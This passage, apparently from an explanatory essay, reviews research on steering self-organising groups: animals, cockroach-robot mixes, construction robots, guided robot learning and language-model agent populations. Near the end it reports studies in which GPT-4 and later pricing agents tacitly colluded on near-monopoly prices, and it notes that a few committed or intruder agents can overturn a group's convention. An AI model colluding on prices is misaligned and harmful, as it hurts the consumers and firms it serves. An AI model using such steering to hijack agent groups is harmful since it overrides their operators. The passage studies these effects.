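The angle at which groups stop compromising and start choosing can be adjusted. Couzin and colleagues added a rule that raises ω by 0.012 per time step, up to 0.4, while an informed animal is moving roughly in its preferred direction. Otherwise the rule lowers ω by 0.0008 per step until it reaches zero, so an animal that the group keeps overruling gives up its preference after at most 500 steps. Under this rule, groups chose one direction even when the two preferred directions were closer together.

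Couzin and colleagues suggest that their model could help in designing groups of robots. The features that make this steering easy also make it hard to protect. If five of a designer's robots are leading a group of 100, an intruder who adds six of his own could outnumber those five and redirect the group, and the other robots could not tell the two sets of leaders apart.

### Robots among cockroaches

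Steering by membership also works on living animals, at least sometimes. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) placed groups of 16 in a round arena one metre across with two shelters, each large enough for the whole group. Each trial lasted three hours.

Cockroaches like the dark, and when one shelter is darker than the other, a group usually gathers there. No insect compares the two. Cockroaches wander into the light shelter as often as into the dark one, but how long they stay depends on the darkness and, above all, on company. Halloy and colleagues measured how likely a cockroach was to leave the light shelter in any given second:

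| Cockroaches under the shelter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving per second | 6.6% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

At these rates, a lone cockroach stays for about 15 seconds on average, while one in a group of six stays for more than five minutes. A cockroach is also about a fifth less likely to leave the dark shelter than the light one. This gives the dark shelter a slight lead, which the presence of other cockroaches then amplifies, much as pheromone does on the ants' bridge. Chance can still tip the group the other way, as it can on the bridge. Without robots, groups made a clear choice in 22 of 30 trials, and they chose the light shelter in 6 of those 22.

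Halloy and colleagues then replaced four of the 16 cockroaches with small wheeled robots. The robots didn't look like cockroaches and took up twice as much floor space, but they carried filter paper soaked in an extract of the scent cockroaches use to recognise one another. A cockroach spent an average of 7.5 seconds in contact with a scented robot, 9.5 seconds with another cockroach, and only 2.5 seconds with an unscented robot. The robots followed the same kind of rule as the insects, staying longer in company, but they stayed longer in the light than in the dark.

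The mixed groups chose the light shelter in 61% of the trials with a clear choice, compared with 27% for groups without robots. In the other 39%, the robots followed the cockroaches to the dark shelter. Whenever a mixed group made a choice, robots and insects ended up under the same shelter.

The experimenters fixed the number of robots, their scent and their preference in advance, but not the outcome of any single trial. They contrast this with an ordinary lure, which they also tested. When they left a motionless scented robot under one shelter, at least 80% of the cockroaches were there at the end of more than two thirds of the trials. The person who placed the lure had decided which shelter it would favour. The mobile robots had no fixed place, and they and the insects influenced each other.

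For an engineer who needs the group in the light shelter, the 39% is a failure rate, and because no controller monitors the result, failures go uncorrected. She could try to improve the odds with more robots or a stronger scent. She could also make the robots respond less to the insects, but that might split the group. In the model that Halloy and colleagues used, robots and cockroaches can settle under different shelters if they have little influence on each other.

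The percentages are rough, because each rests on only about two dozen clear choices. The model also predicts the mixed groups better than the unmixed ones. It predicted that 60% of groups with robots would choose the light shelter, and 61% did. Without robots, it predicted that 89% would choose the dark shelter, but only 73% did. An engineer shouldn't rely on the model to calculate how many robots she needs.

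### Compiling a building into local rules

Informed animals and scented robots change the odds of an outcome, but a construction team has to build the specific structure it was asked for. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, by Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), describes how to get such a definite result from robots that follow local rules. The approach is modeled on termite mounds, which millions of insects build without central direction.

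The user specifies a structure made of square bricks, and a compiler translates that design into a map of the site. For every position on the ground, the map gives the height of the finished stack and the neighbouring positions to which robots may travel. All robots carry the same map and run the same program, and they need only a new map to build something else. They coordinate through the bricks already in place. This is stigmergy, or communication through changes to a shared environment, and the ants' pheromone trails work in the same way.

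A robot can climb up or down only one brick at a time, and it can't push a brick into a gap between two others. Careless building could therefore block the site for good. A robot that carries a brick onto a stack checks three conditions:

1. The stack is lower than the map requires.
2. Every stack just before it on the route is higher or already finished.
3. Every stack just after it is equally high, unless the finished structure has a step there that robots can't climb.

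If all three conditions hold, the robot moves to the next position and puts its brick on the stack it just left. Otherwise, it carries the brick further along the route.

Suppose the route starts at a brick S that is already in place. It continues to B, where the map requires two bricks, and then to C, where it requires one:

```
start      brick 1    brick 2    brick 3

                                   #
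#          # #        # # #      # # #
S B C      S B C      S B C      S B C
```

The first robot finds B and C empty and puts its brick on B. The next robot also reaches B, which still needs a brick, but the third condition fails because C is lower. A second brick on B would create a drop of two bricks that no robot could climb down. The robot therefore walks on and puts its brick on C. B and C are now equally high, so the third robot can finish B.

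Werfel and colleagues prove that robots following these rules always complete the structure without blocking the site or getting stuck halfway, however many take part. The compiler either finds a valid map or reports that none exists for the chosen starting brick. The physical demonstration used only three robots and 48 bricks, and a person had to refill the supply each time a robot took a brick. The robots don't need to know who else is working, and according to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, the others carry on if one breaks down. Even so, Radhika Nagpal, who led the work, says in *Self-organizing robots* (2014) that people may eventually want something between a centralised and a decentralised system.

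### Is this just programming?

A critic can object that compiling a building into rules for robots is ordinary programming. Every compiler turns a description of what somebody wants into small instructions that achieve it, and nobody calls the output of a payroll program emergent. The user specifies the structure, and the proof guarantees it. The finished building would also fail the surprise test, at least with anyone who had seen the map.

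The map specifies the finished building but not a series of actions for each robot, which is why Werfel and colleagues emphasise that it isn't a plan in the traditional sense. It works for any number of robots and leaves the order and timing of their actions flexible, so they can construct the same building in different ways.

How much the robots can decide depends on the structure. In the example with S, B and C, the bricks can arrive only in the order B, C, B. The robots settle only who brings which brick, and three robots can divide three bricks in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. If two such wings extend from S in different directions, the order within each wing is still fixed, but the robots can switch between the wings at any point. This gives 20 possible orders for the six bricks and 3⁶ = 729 ways to divide the work. In an earlier paper, *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective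 Construction System* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2011), the robots pick a branch at random wherever the route divides.

The reply successfully defends self-organisation, since no foreman inside or outside the team assigns the work, but it is a weaker defence of emergence. An ordinary program that runs on several processors may also leave open which processor does which task, and this doesn't make its output emergent. The finished building isn't emergent by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition either, because every robot carries a representation of it. The temporary staircases that form during construction are better candidates for emergence. The map contains only the final heights, so the intermediate shapes come from the robots' local checks.

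The objection is much weaker against another group of algorithms in the same work, in which nobody specifies the layout. In one of them, robots extend a network of paths one brick high. A robot that reaches the end of a long enough path turns left or right with a probability that the designer sets; otherwise it continues straight. Before it lays a brick, it checks that the surrounding area is empty, so that an aisle at least two bricks wide remains between paths. The designer can guarantee that robots will always be able to walk around the structure, but neither she nor any robot has a plan of the network. As with the corridor, the limit is proven and the result is open, but no control layer has to restore the limit after a violation, because the robots keep to it with every brick they lay.

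A hybrid version adds specified buildings to a random layout. Robots first build a main path with side paths of random length. At the end of each side path, they build a small fort, a small tower or a pair of staircases, marked for later robots by a row of one, two or three raised bricks respectively. The row starts with one raised brick. A robot leaves it at one with probability 1/3 or adds a second. If the row has two, a robot leaves it or adds a third with equal probability. The fort therefore has a probability of 1/3, the tower 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the staircases the remaining 1/3. A compiled map specifies every brick of each fort, but the number and locations of the forts depend on what the robots do during construction.

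## When does control destroy emergence?

A keeper can interfere with the ants' choice of route in several ways. If she wipes off every trail as soon as an ant lays it, the ants wander and no route forms. If she paints pheromone along the short branch every few minutes, the traffic looks the same as before, but she has chosen the branch for them. If she puts a barrier across the long branch, the ants still mark the short one themselves, but they have no other route when it breaks.

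Someone who says that control destroys emergence could mean any of these losses:

1. The macro pattern disappears.
2. The pattern remains, but somebody outside the system now dictates it.
3. The components can no longer find a new arrangement after a disturbance.

Any one of these can occur without the others, and they don't matter equally to everyone. Losing a pattern may be the purpose of control, as when a building manager wants the lifts to stop bunching. Dictation matters most to someone who accepts De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, because a dictated pattern no longer arises from the components' interactions. Loss of adaptability matters most to engineers in organic computing, who wanted robustness above all. This loss is also easy to overlook until something breaks.

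### Ashby's case against self-organisation

The complaint about dictation assumes that the system would organise itself if people left it alone. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that no system strictly does so. The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the argument in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. By a system's organisation, Ashby means the rule that takes its present state to its next one. A self-organising system would at least have to change that rule, and there seem to be only two ways to do it:

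- The rule could depend on the system's current state. But then the old rule, the new rule and the condition for switching form a single rule, which hasn't changed.
- The rule could depend on an outside input. Then the organisation does change, but the system hasn't changed it by itself. If we count the source of the input as part of the system, the larger system again has one fixed rule.

The beetle cage is an example. If the system is only the beetles, its rule changes from outside whenever the breeder adjusts the growth rate. If the system includes the breeder, the next generation depends on the present one as follows:

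x' = (3.9 + 10(x − 0.744)) x(1 − x) if x is within 0.005 of 0.744

x' = 3.9 x(1 − x) otherwise

This is one rule with two cases, and it is the same in every generation.

Ashby accepted that order can form without a designer. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes him as calling it "perfectly straightforward" for separate parts to join up. But he denied that a machine could change by itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. It could only appear to do so if coupled to a second machine that changed it. His own homeostat, an electrical device that found stable settings after a disturbance, had such a second part. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's paper, attributes the device's apparent self-organisation entirely to an upper level that reset the lower one at random.

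Fifteen years earlier, Ashby had seemed to hold the opposite view, arguing in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) that a machine could follow fixed laws and still reorganise itself. According to Shalizi, the 1947 paper uses the same notion of organisation and shows how organisation can *apparently* change. Some variables stay constant and jump only when others cross a threshold. An observer who leaves these variables out of the description will see the rest of the machine switch to a new rule.

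### Where the system ends

Ashby's argument weakens the worry about the "self" in controlled self-organisation. If no system organises itself in his strict sense, a controller can't take that ability away. The argument applies to a wild ant colony as much as to a bank of lifts with an observer/controller.

The two still differ under De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, as long as the observer/controller lies outside the system's boundary. Ashby's own solution was to move that boundary, saying that "the self must be enlarged" to include an outside agent (quoted in Berrisford). Researchers in organic computing do this when they count the control layer as part of the system.

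The outside agent can consist of the system's own members. Berrisford gives the example of two tennis players who stop their match, agree on a new rule and start again. While they discuss the rule, the same two people belong to a higher-level system. Robots in a coalition do something similar when they stop work to reassign their tasks, which can be called control from outside the production process even though the robots do it themselves.

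Shalizi doubts that Ashby's definition captures what most people mean by self-organisation. In *Self-Organization* he proposes measuring a process's complexity by how much information is needed to predict its future, and calling the process self-organising when that amount rises. Suppose ants cross a bridge with two equal branches. The first ant picks a branch at random, and no information about the past helps predict which. Later, predicting the ants' choices requires one bit of information, which is the branch that carries the trail. By this measure the colony has organised itself, although every ant has followed the same rule throughout.

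Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, go to the other extreme. They argue that any dynamical system can count as self-organising if an observer describes it at a suitable level and with suitable variables. One of their examples has four states with changing probabilities, which could stand for the position and activity of a cockroach:

| | Left, resting | Left, walking | Right, resting | Right, walking |
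|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Later | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

An observer who records only the side sees a change from 50–50 to 40–60. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97, so order has increased slightly. Another observer, who records only whether the insect is resting, sees a change from 20–80 to 50–50. The entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1, so order has decreased.

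Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of looking at systems rather than a class of systems. That goes a little far, since the two entropies are matters of fact once observers have chosen their variables. But it does mean nobody can show that control has destroyed a pattern without first saying which variables make it up.

### Guidance in place of instructions

Mikhail Prokopenko and others have developed guided self-organisation, an approach that addresses the paradox by giving up precise control. The designer constrains a process that already produces order and lets the process determine the details. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) describes the task as finding or designing dynamics with particular attractors, the states or cycles that a system tends towards by itself.

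*Robot Learning by Guided Self-Organization* (Martius, Der and Herrmann, 2014) illustrates the idea with seashell patterns. Chemicals that react and spread produce the pattern, while simple chemical gradients guide it into the form typical of the species. The genome would need to be much longer if it described every spot. Changing the gradient is enough to change the pattern, though it may be hard to find the gradient that produces a particular pattern.

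They also see a similarity to the control of chaos. When a robot at rest is about to move, a tiny fluctuation determines whether it goes forwards or backwards. A weak push from outside at that moment can determine the direction instead, and the robot produces the rest of the movement as it would have done anyway.

### A robot that won't sit still

The most direct evidence for guided self-organisation comes from simulated robots. Each robot is a single body whose parts physically constrain one another, much as the members of a group do. The results apply to groups of separate agents only by analogy.

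Georg Martius and his colleagues started with robots that had no goal. A controller turns sensor readings into motor commands, and an internal model predicts the next readings. A robot that learnt only to reduce its prediction error might stop moving, because a motionless robot is easy to predict. The learning rule, called homeokinesis, therefore favours sensitivity as well. For a robot with one sensor, it reduces the quantity

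E = (ξ / L)²

Here ξ is the prediction error, and L is how strongly the next sensor reading responds to a change in the present one. If ξ is 0.1, E is 0.04 at L = 0.5 but 0.01 at L = 1. The robot can reduce E by predicting better or by becoming more sensitive. Because the motor commands have an upper limit, the sensitivity can't grow without limit.

One of the robots is a ball with three weights inside that motors can shift. At first the ball lies still and its sensors register only noise. Its sensitivity increases until it amplifies the noise and starts to roll. After a while it switches to rolling about a different axis. Nobody programmed it to roll, and it is hard to predict how long each movement will last.

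To give such a robot a goal, Martius and colleagues add a second error, which measures how far the robot is from what the designer wants. Each learning step is then a mixture:

(1 − γ) × (step that reduces E) + γ × (step that reduces the goal error)

The guidance factor γ sets the strength of the guidance, from 0, where the robot only organises itself, to 1, where it only pursues the goal. The program also rescales the second step because E can vary by several orders of magnitude. Without rescaling, the goal would have too little influence at some times and too much at others. Because of this rescaling, values of γ far below 1 can have large effects, and γ doesn't measure the share of the behaviour that comes from outside.

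### What stronger guidance did

In all four of these experiments, moderate guidance achieved more than either extreme:

| Robot and goal | No guidance | Moderate guidance | Too much guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball that should roll about one axis | No preferred axis | Up to 75% of the time about that axis | Erratic results; the ball gets trapped in some random behaviour |
| Wheeled robot with a camera that should push balls | A ball in sight for about 100 seconds in half an hour | About 600 seconds | At γ = 1, mostly stuck at the walls |
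| Ring of 13 joints that should roll one way | Slow, in both directions equally | Fast, in the chosen direction | Slower again |
| Artificial hand whose fingers should move together | Fingers move independently | About as coordinated as human fingers | Fingers lose their independence |

The ring shows why speed fell again. Martius and colleagues set each motor's target to the current value of another motor, roughly opposite. Motor 1 takes its target from motor 8, motor 8 from motor 2, motor 2 from motor 9, and so on through all 13. If the motors followed these links exactly, they would all have the same value, and the ring could not roll, because rolling requires its joints to bend by different amounts. The links therefore help only as a slight bias. Strong guidance also disturbed the sensitive state in which the robot generates movement at all, so in this case too much control prevented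 both the desired movement and the emergence.

Behavior became less varied as guidance increased, at least for the ring. At γ = 0.001 the ring moved slowly and kept changing its posture, while at γ = 0.003 it rolled fast, with a nearly constant posture and only small exploratory movements. The wheeled robot, however, covered more ground with moderate guidance than with none, because it drove straighter while following the balls.

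Guidance can even bring out behaviour that a robot rarely shows unguided. In another set of experiments, a reward r changed only how fast the ball's controller learnt. The designers multiplied E by 1 − tanh(r), which is about 0.24 for a reward of 1 and 1.76 for a penalty of 1, so a penalised robot changes its behaviour about seven times as fast as a rewarded one. When an unguided ball begins to spin, its model predicts the new movement poorly, and the ball soon stops spinning. Rewarding the spin slows the controller's changes, which gives the model time to learn the movement. Nearly all of the 20 balls rewarded for spinning spun fast, while unrewarded ones rarely did.

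Rewarding speed was less reliable. *Guided Self-organisation for Autonomous Robot Development* (Martius, Herrmann and Der, 2007) reported that rewarded balls were, on average, about twice as fast as the others. The 2014 chapter also reported a clear average gain over 20 runs, but no gain in some runs.

The test of adaptation used the robot with the camera, at γ = 0.1. About every ten minutes, the experimenters moved the camera without any signal to the controller, first tilting it, then pointing it backwards and finally turning it upside down. After a change, the robot's earlier learning could steer it away from the balls it was meant to push. Its performance dropped each time and recovered within ten minutes, except when the camera faced backwards and the robot's own body blocked part of the view. Larger prediction errors made the robot learn faster, which helped it adapt.

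This shows that adaptation can survive moderate guidance, but not how it declines as guidance grows, because the experimenters didn't repeat the camera test at higher values of γ. At γ = 1 the robot couldn't move in a coordinated way, so there was no coordinated movement to disturb.

Martius and Herrmann claim in *Variants of guided self-organization for robot control* that guidance can change a robot's behaviour to suit a goal without reducing its self-induced activity. This fits the results only when guidance is moderate. They are more precise in a short paper, *Development of goal-oriented behavior in self-learning robots* (2011), where they say that guidance works best when the goal's effect is rather weak. Designers have to find the right strength by trial, and it was about 0.003 for the ring and 0.03 for the hand. Martius and colleagues also admit that their method suits a limited range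 of goals and can't guarantee the best result, and that a simple hand-written controller could push balls too.

Even so, the experiments count against the three-line argument. The ring with weak guidance rolled in the direction its designers chose but still had to find out how to roll. Only stronger control destroyed this ability.

### Three checks

The experiments suggest three checks for whether control has destroyed emergence in a particular system. They are a synthesis of the evidence and not an established method:

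1. Remove the control and see what remains.
2. Count how much of the pattern's specification comes from outside.
3. Disturb the system in a way that nobody planned for.

The table applies them to the production cell, the cockroaches and the guided robots.

| System | Control removed | Specification from outside | Unplanned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cell | Works until a tool in use breaks | A condition that leaves six allocations open | Handles any order of tool failures with a valid allocation left, but not a blunt drill that registers as working |
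| Cockroaches | Groups still choose a shelter, usually the dark one | A preference for the light shelter | Not tested |
| Guided robots | Still move, but without favouring the goal | A target or reward, or links between motors, but no finished movement | Recovered after changes to the camera at γ = 0.1 |

The checks give the most clearly different results for the production cell. Removing its control layer seems harmless until a drill breaks during use and the cell can't reorganise. The control provides the adaptability that critics say it should take away. Anyone who removes the control should therefore also disturb the system afterwards.

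The cockroaches' ability to reach a common choice doesn't depend on the robots, but the majority choosing the light shelter does.

Removing the control is not a useful check when the control is part of the components' own rules. For instance, the termite-inspired construction robots couldn't build at all without their map. The other two checks are more informative here. By the second, the map dictates the building, but the team still does well by the third because the map leaves the division of labour to the robots.

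Schmeck's degree of autonomy counts configurations, but when the outside influence only shifts the odds, one has to compare the odds with and without the control, not just measure how much uncertainty is left. Without robots, the cockroaches' 27–73 split between the light and dark shelters has an entropy of 0.84 bits. With robots, the 61–39 split has 0.96 bits. Entropy rose because the robots pushed against the group's usual preference, so judging by entropy alone would suggest that being steered had made the group freer.

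An unplanned disturbance is the hardest check to carry out fairly, because a designer who picks it will tend to pick one she has prepared for, such as another broken drill. It would be better to leave the choice to someone who knows what the system is for but hasn't seen how it works.

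## What has been found when groups of AI agents are steered?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. Researchers turn it into an agent by giving it a prompt that describes a situation and a goal, then treating its reply as an action. In a group, each agent acts on what its own prompt contains. Researchers have tried three ways to steer such groups, mostly in simple games: rewording the prompts, adding agents that follow a fixed strategy, and changing the conditions under which all the agents act.

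### A convention that nobody proposed

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but didn't mention that it belonged to a group, so no agent could aim for a convention that everyone shared.

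The groups still settled on a single letter with all four models tested: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from Meta, and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Llama 3 agents also agreed in groups of 200. Such a convention is emergent by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, because it arises from encounters between pairs of agents and no agent represents it as a property of the group.

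Agreement alone is weak evidence of emergence, though. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, every group settled on A, but this was little more than the sum of the agents' individual preferences, because nearly every agent picked A in its first encounter.

Later studies found the same effect in newer models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared 12 models with human data. In the classical naming game, where agents follow a few fixed rules instead of using a language model, a group needs a median of 2,076 interactions to agree. The language models whose agents reached agreement were all 2 to 28 times faster.

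### A bias that single agents lack

Ashery and colleagues then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and compared what single agents chose in their first encounter with what whole groups settled on:

| Model | Single agents choosing M at first | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

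None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%, yet most groups ended up with M. Claude's split of 26 to 14 may be due to chance, since a fair coin would produce one at least as uneven about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the pair of letters. With F and J, only 24 of 40 Llama 3 groups settled on the more popular letter.

The bias comes from how agents use their memory. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. Agents treat the two letters alike until they have had two mismatches in a row. An agent that has tried M and then Q without success goes back to M 85% of the time, but one that has tried Q and then M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, the average probability of choosing M has risen to about 56%.

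A simple model explains how such a slight preference can decide the outcome. Each agent keeps a list of the names it has heard. When one agent uses a name its partner already knows, both delete all other names. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds a bias to this model. An agent that knows both names picks one with a fixed probability p instead of 1/2. In similar simulations by Ashery and colleagues, even a small bias led the whole group to the favoured name.

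The convention is probably also weakly emergent. With two letters, an encounter can go four ways, so five encounters can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different memories. An engineer can measure how often an agent picks M after each of these, and after the shorter memories at the start of a game. Those frequencies make up the complete micro rule, which is enough to simulate the group. A forecast based only on the second encounter would be wrong about the letter, because Llama 3.1 agents lean slightly towards Q at that stage, by 51.3% to 48.7%.

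However, there may be shortcuts to forecasting a group's behaviour. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the tools of statistical physics can describe how these groups reach consensus, though the outcome depends on the language model. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes recent work that predicted a group's behaviour from that of individual agents. As such methods improve, forecasts will need less simulation. This is further evidence against Premise 1 of the three-line argument, because the group still produces its conventions collectively even if someone can predict them.

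### How many committed agents it takes

To test whether a minority could overturn a convention, Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter. They then introduced committed agents, which always chose the other letter. This resembles the steering of animal groups by informed members, except that a committed agent never responds to its neighbours. The table gives the smallest number that converted the whole group:

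| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A critical number of zero means that Llama 3.1 groups gave up Q without any committed agents, while 16 out of 24 is a majority. Groups with fewer committed agents than the critical number ended up in a mixed state, in which the committed agents kept using their letter and most of the others kept using theirs.

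The figures for different models aren't strictly comparable. The Llama 3 groups were twice as large, their agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and each test had three runs instead of ten. For the other models, the committed agents had 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Language models also differ from people in how large a committed minority must be to replace a group's convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* could estimate this size for only seven of its 12 models, and none of the estimates fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. In one run, six committed agents in a group of 24 replaced the convention within 162 interactions.

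*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that which agents can meet also affects how quickly conventions form and how well they resist a committed minority. For three of its four models, groups agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other, and slowest on random networks in which all agents had the same number of neighbours. Earlier studies of naming games on networks used only small groups, such as the 16 agents with three neighbours each in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026).

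A designer therefore can't apply a critical size measured on one model to another. If she underestimates it, her committed agents will divide the group instead of converting it. An intruder faces the same uncertainty, but that is little protection for a group that one agent in 48 can convert.

Committed agents leave the spread of the convention to the group, and nobody decides when each agent switches or whom it converts next. But with only two letters to choose from, the final convention contains one bit of information, and the committed agents supply it. By the second of the three checks, how much of the pattern comes from outside, they determine the content of the convention completely.

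### Testing for more than the sum of the agents

Agreement is easy to see in the naming game, but coordination is harder to recognise when a task requires agents to do different things. Riedl (2025) studied such a task in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the proposals must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or what the others propose. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

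Suppose ten agents must propose numbers that sum to 250, and each proposes 20. The sum is 200, which is too low. If everyone adds 10, the sum is 300, which is too high, and if everyone then subtracts 10, the sum is 200 again. Agents that all react the same way can repeat this forever. If five add 10 and the other five stay at 20, the group reaches 250.

To find out whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents, Riedl compared how well the whole and its parts predict what the whole will do next. One of his measures is

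S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)]

V is the group's error in this round, V′ is its error in the next, and X₁ to Xₙ are the individual proposals, each measured from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one quantity by knowing another. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate predictions from each agent's proposal added together.

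Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, V records only whether their choices match, and they will match in the next round exactly if they match now. V then gives one bit of information about V′, its value in the next round, but neither agent's choice gives any by itself, so the score S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both agents make the same random choice in the first round and repeat it forever, and let V be that choice. V gives one bit about V′, but so does each agent, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Agents that duplicate one another lower the score, so a negative score doesn't prove that nothing emerged.

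Riedl's second measure was the synergy between pairs of agents, meaning the information about their next choices that their present choices provide together but neither provides alone. For both measures, he compared the real data with shuffled versions in which he mixed up the agents' identities or shifted their histories in time relative to one another.

### What the prompts changed

The main experiment used groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, in its April 2025 version. Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each:

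- The plain prompt contained only the rules.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values.
- The third prompt combined a persona with the instruction to think about what other agents might do.

Both measures were above zero for all three prompts, so Riedl concludes that the groups are capable of emergence. The evidence is strong only when pooled, because it consists of many weak results in the same direction. On the first measure, about 3.5% of groups had a result significant at the 5% level. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so no single group's result is convincing.

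The third prompt had a clearer effect on coordination. Riedl measured how well the proposals of any three agents predict the group's next error. They predicted almost nothing with the first two prompts, but did significantly better than chance with the third. Agents given the third prompt also differed from one another in more consistent ways, as if they had taken on roles. But three agents predicted no more than the best pair among them. Riedl attributes this to the fact that the agents never see each other and can only adjust to the total.

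Steering made these groups more orderly, but it didn't make GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful at the game. The evidence for emergence on the first measure was weakest with the third prompt. However, agents that align with one another duplicate information, which lowers the score, so the weaker evidence doesn't necessarily mean that the instruction reduced emergence. One can't tell how control affects emergence from this measure alone.

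Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3 gave similar results and also succeeded more often with the second and third prompts. Some Qwen3 agents, however, got stuck reasoning about how to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback. The small Llama-3.1-8B mostly went back and forth between too high and too low, and the prompts did little to help.

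The study covers only one task, and Riedl had too little data to measure synergy among more than two agents reliably. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use such tests whenever they claim emergence in AI, and includes groups of language-model agents among its examples. This would be better than relying on surprise. But a complete analysis quickly becomes impossible as the number of components grows, so in practice the tests mostly cover pairs.

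### How wording changed prices

The steering in the guessing game was deliberate, but Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that people can also steer agents unintentionally. In their simulated market, two firms sell similar products, and each has a GPT-4 agent set its prices. Each run lasts 300 periods. After each period, an agent sees both prices and its own sales and profit, then writes plans for its next turn. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

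Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price of 1.92, the two firms together earn as much as possible, as if one owner controlled both.

Every agent's main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The first version of the prompt added that agents shouldn't "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and reminded agents that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Neither version mentioned cooperating with the other firm.

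Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times in December 2023 and January 2024. With the second prompt, prices in the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks. With the first prompt, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profits came close to the maximum. Agents given the first prompt also said, when asked, that low prices sell more, so the second prompt's reminder of this added no new information.

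To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans. Of about 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. An agent's plans may not determine its price, so they also reset a run to an earlier period and changed the plans. When they replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a higher price. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting the competitor, prices fell by an average of 0.05 with the first prompt and 0.025 with the second.

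An agent's price also depends on its interaction with its rival, so it can't be predicted from the agent's own instructions alone. When the two firms used different prompts, the agent with the first prompt charged more than its rival and earned less. But it charged less than agents with the first prompt did when they faced each other.

Even so, the high prices are a weaker example of emergence than the naming conventions. There are only two agents, and both see all the prices, so each has information about the macro level. An agent that plans to avoid starting a price war by keeping prices high comes close to having a plan of the whole, which De Wolf and Holvoet's definition excludes.

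*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another simulated market. Two firms could each produce two goods, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than the other firm could. In all ten runs reported by Lin and colleagues, the agents divided the market almost completely without communicating directly, and each firm specialised in the good it made more cheaply.

### Another wording and other models

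One attempt to lower prices failed. In theory, a firm that cares less about the future has less reason to avoid a price war. In spring 2025, Fish and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt to say that profit now is always better than profit later. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents give it more weight.

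In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with the newer GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The first prompt therefore still led to high prices with a newer model, but they didn't test the second prompt, so these runs don't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to the wording as the earlier model was.

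Fish and colleagues mention that their 2025 follow-up study found the same tendency toward high prices, to varying degrees, in several other models, including some from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series.

### The incident at Hugging Face

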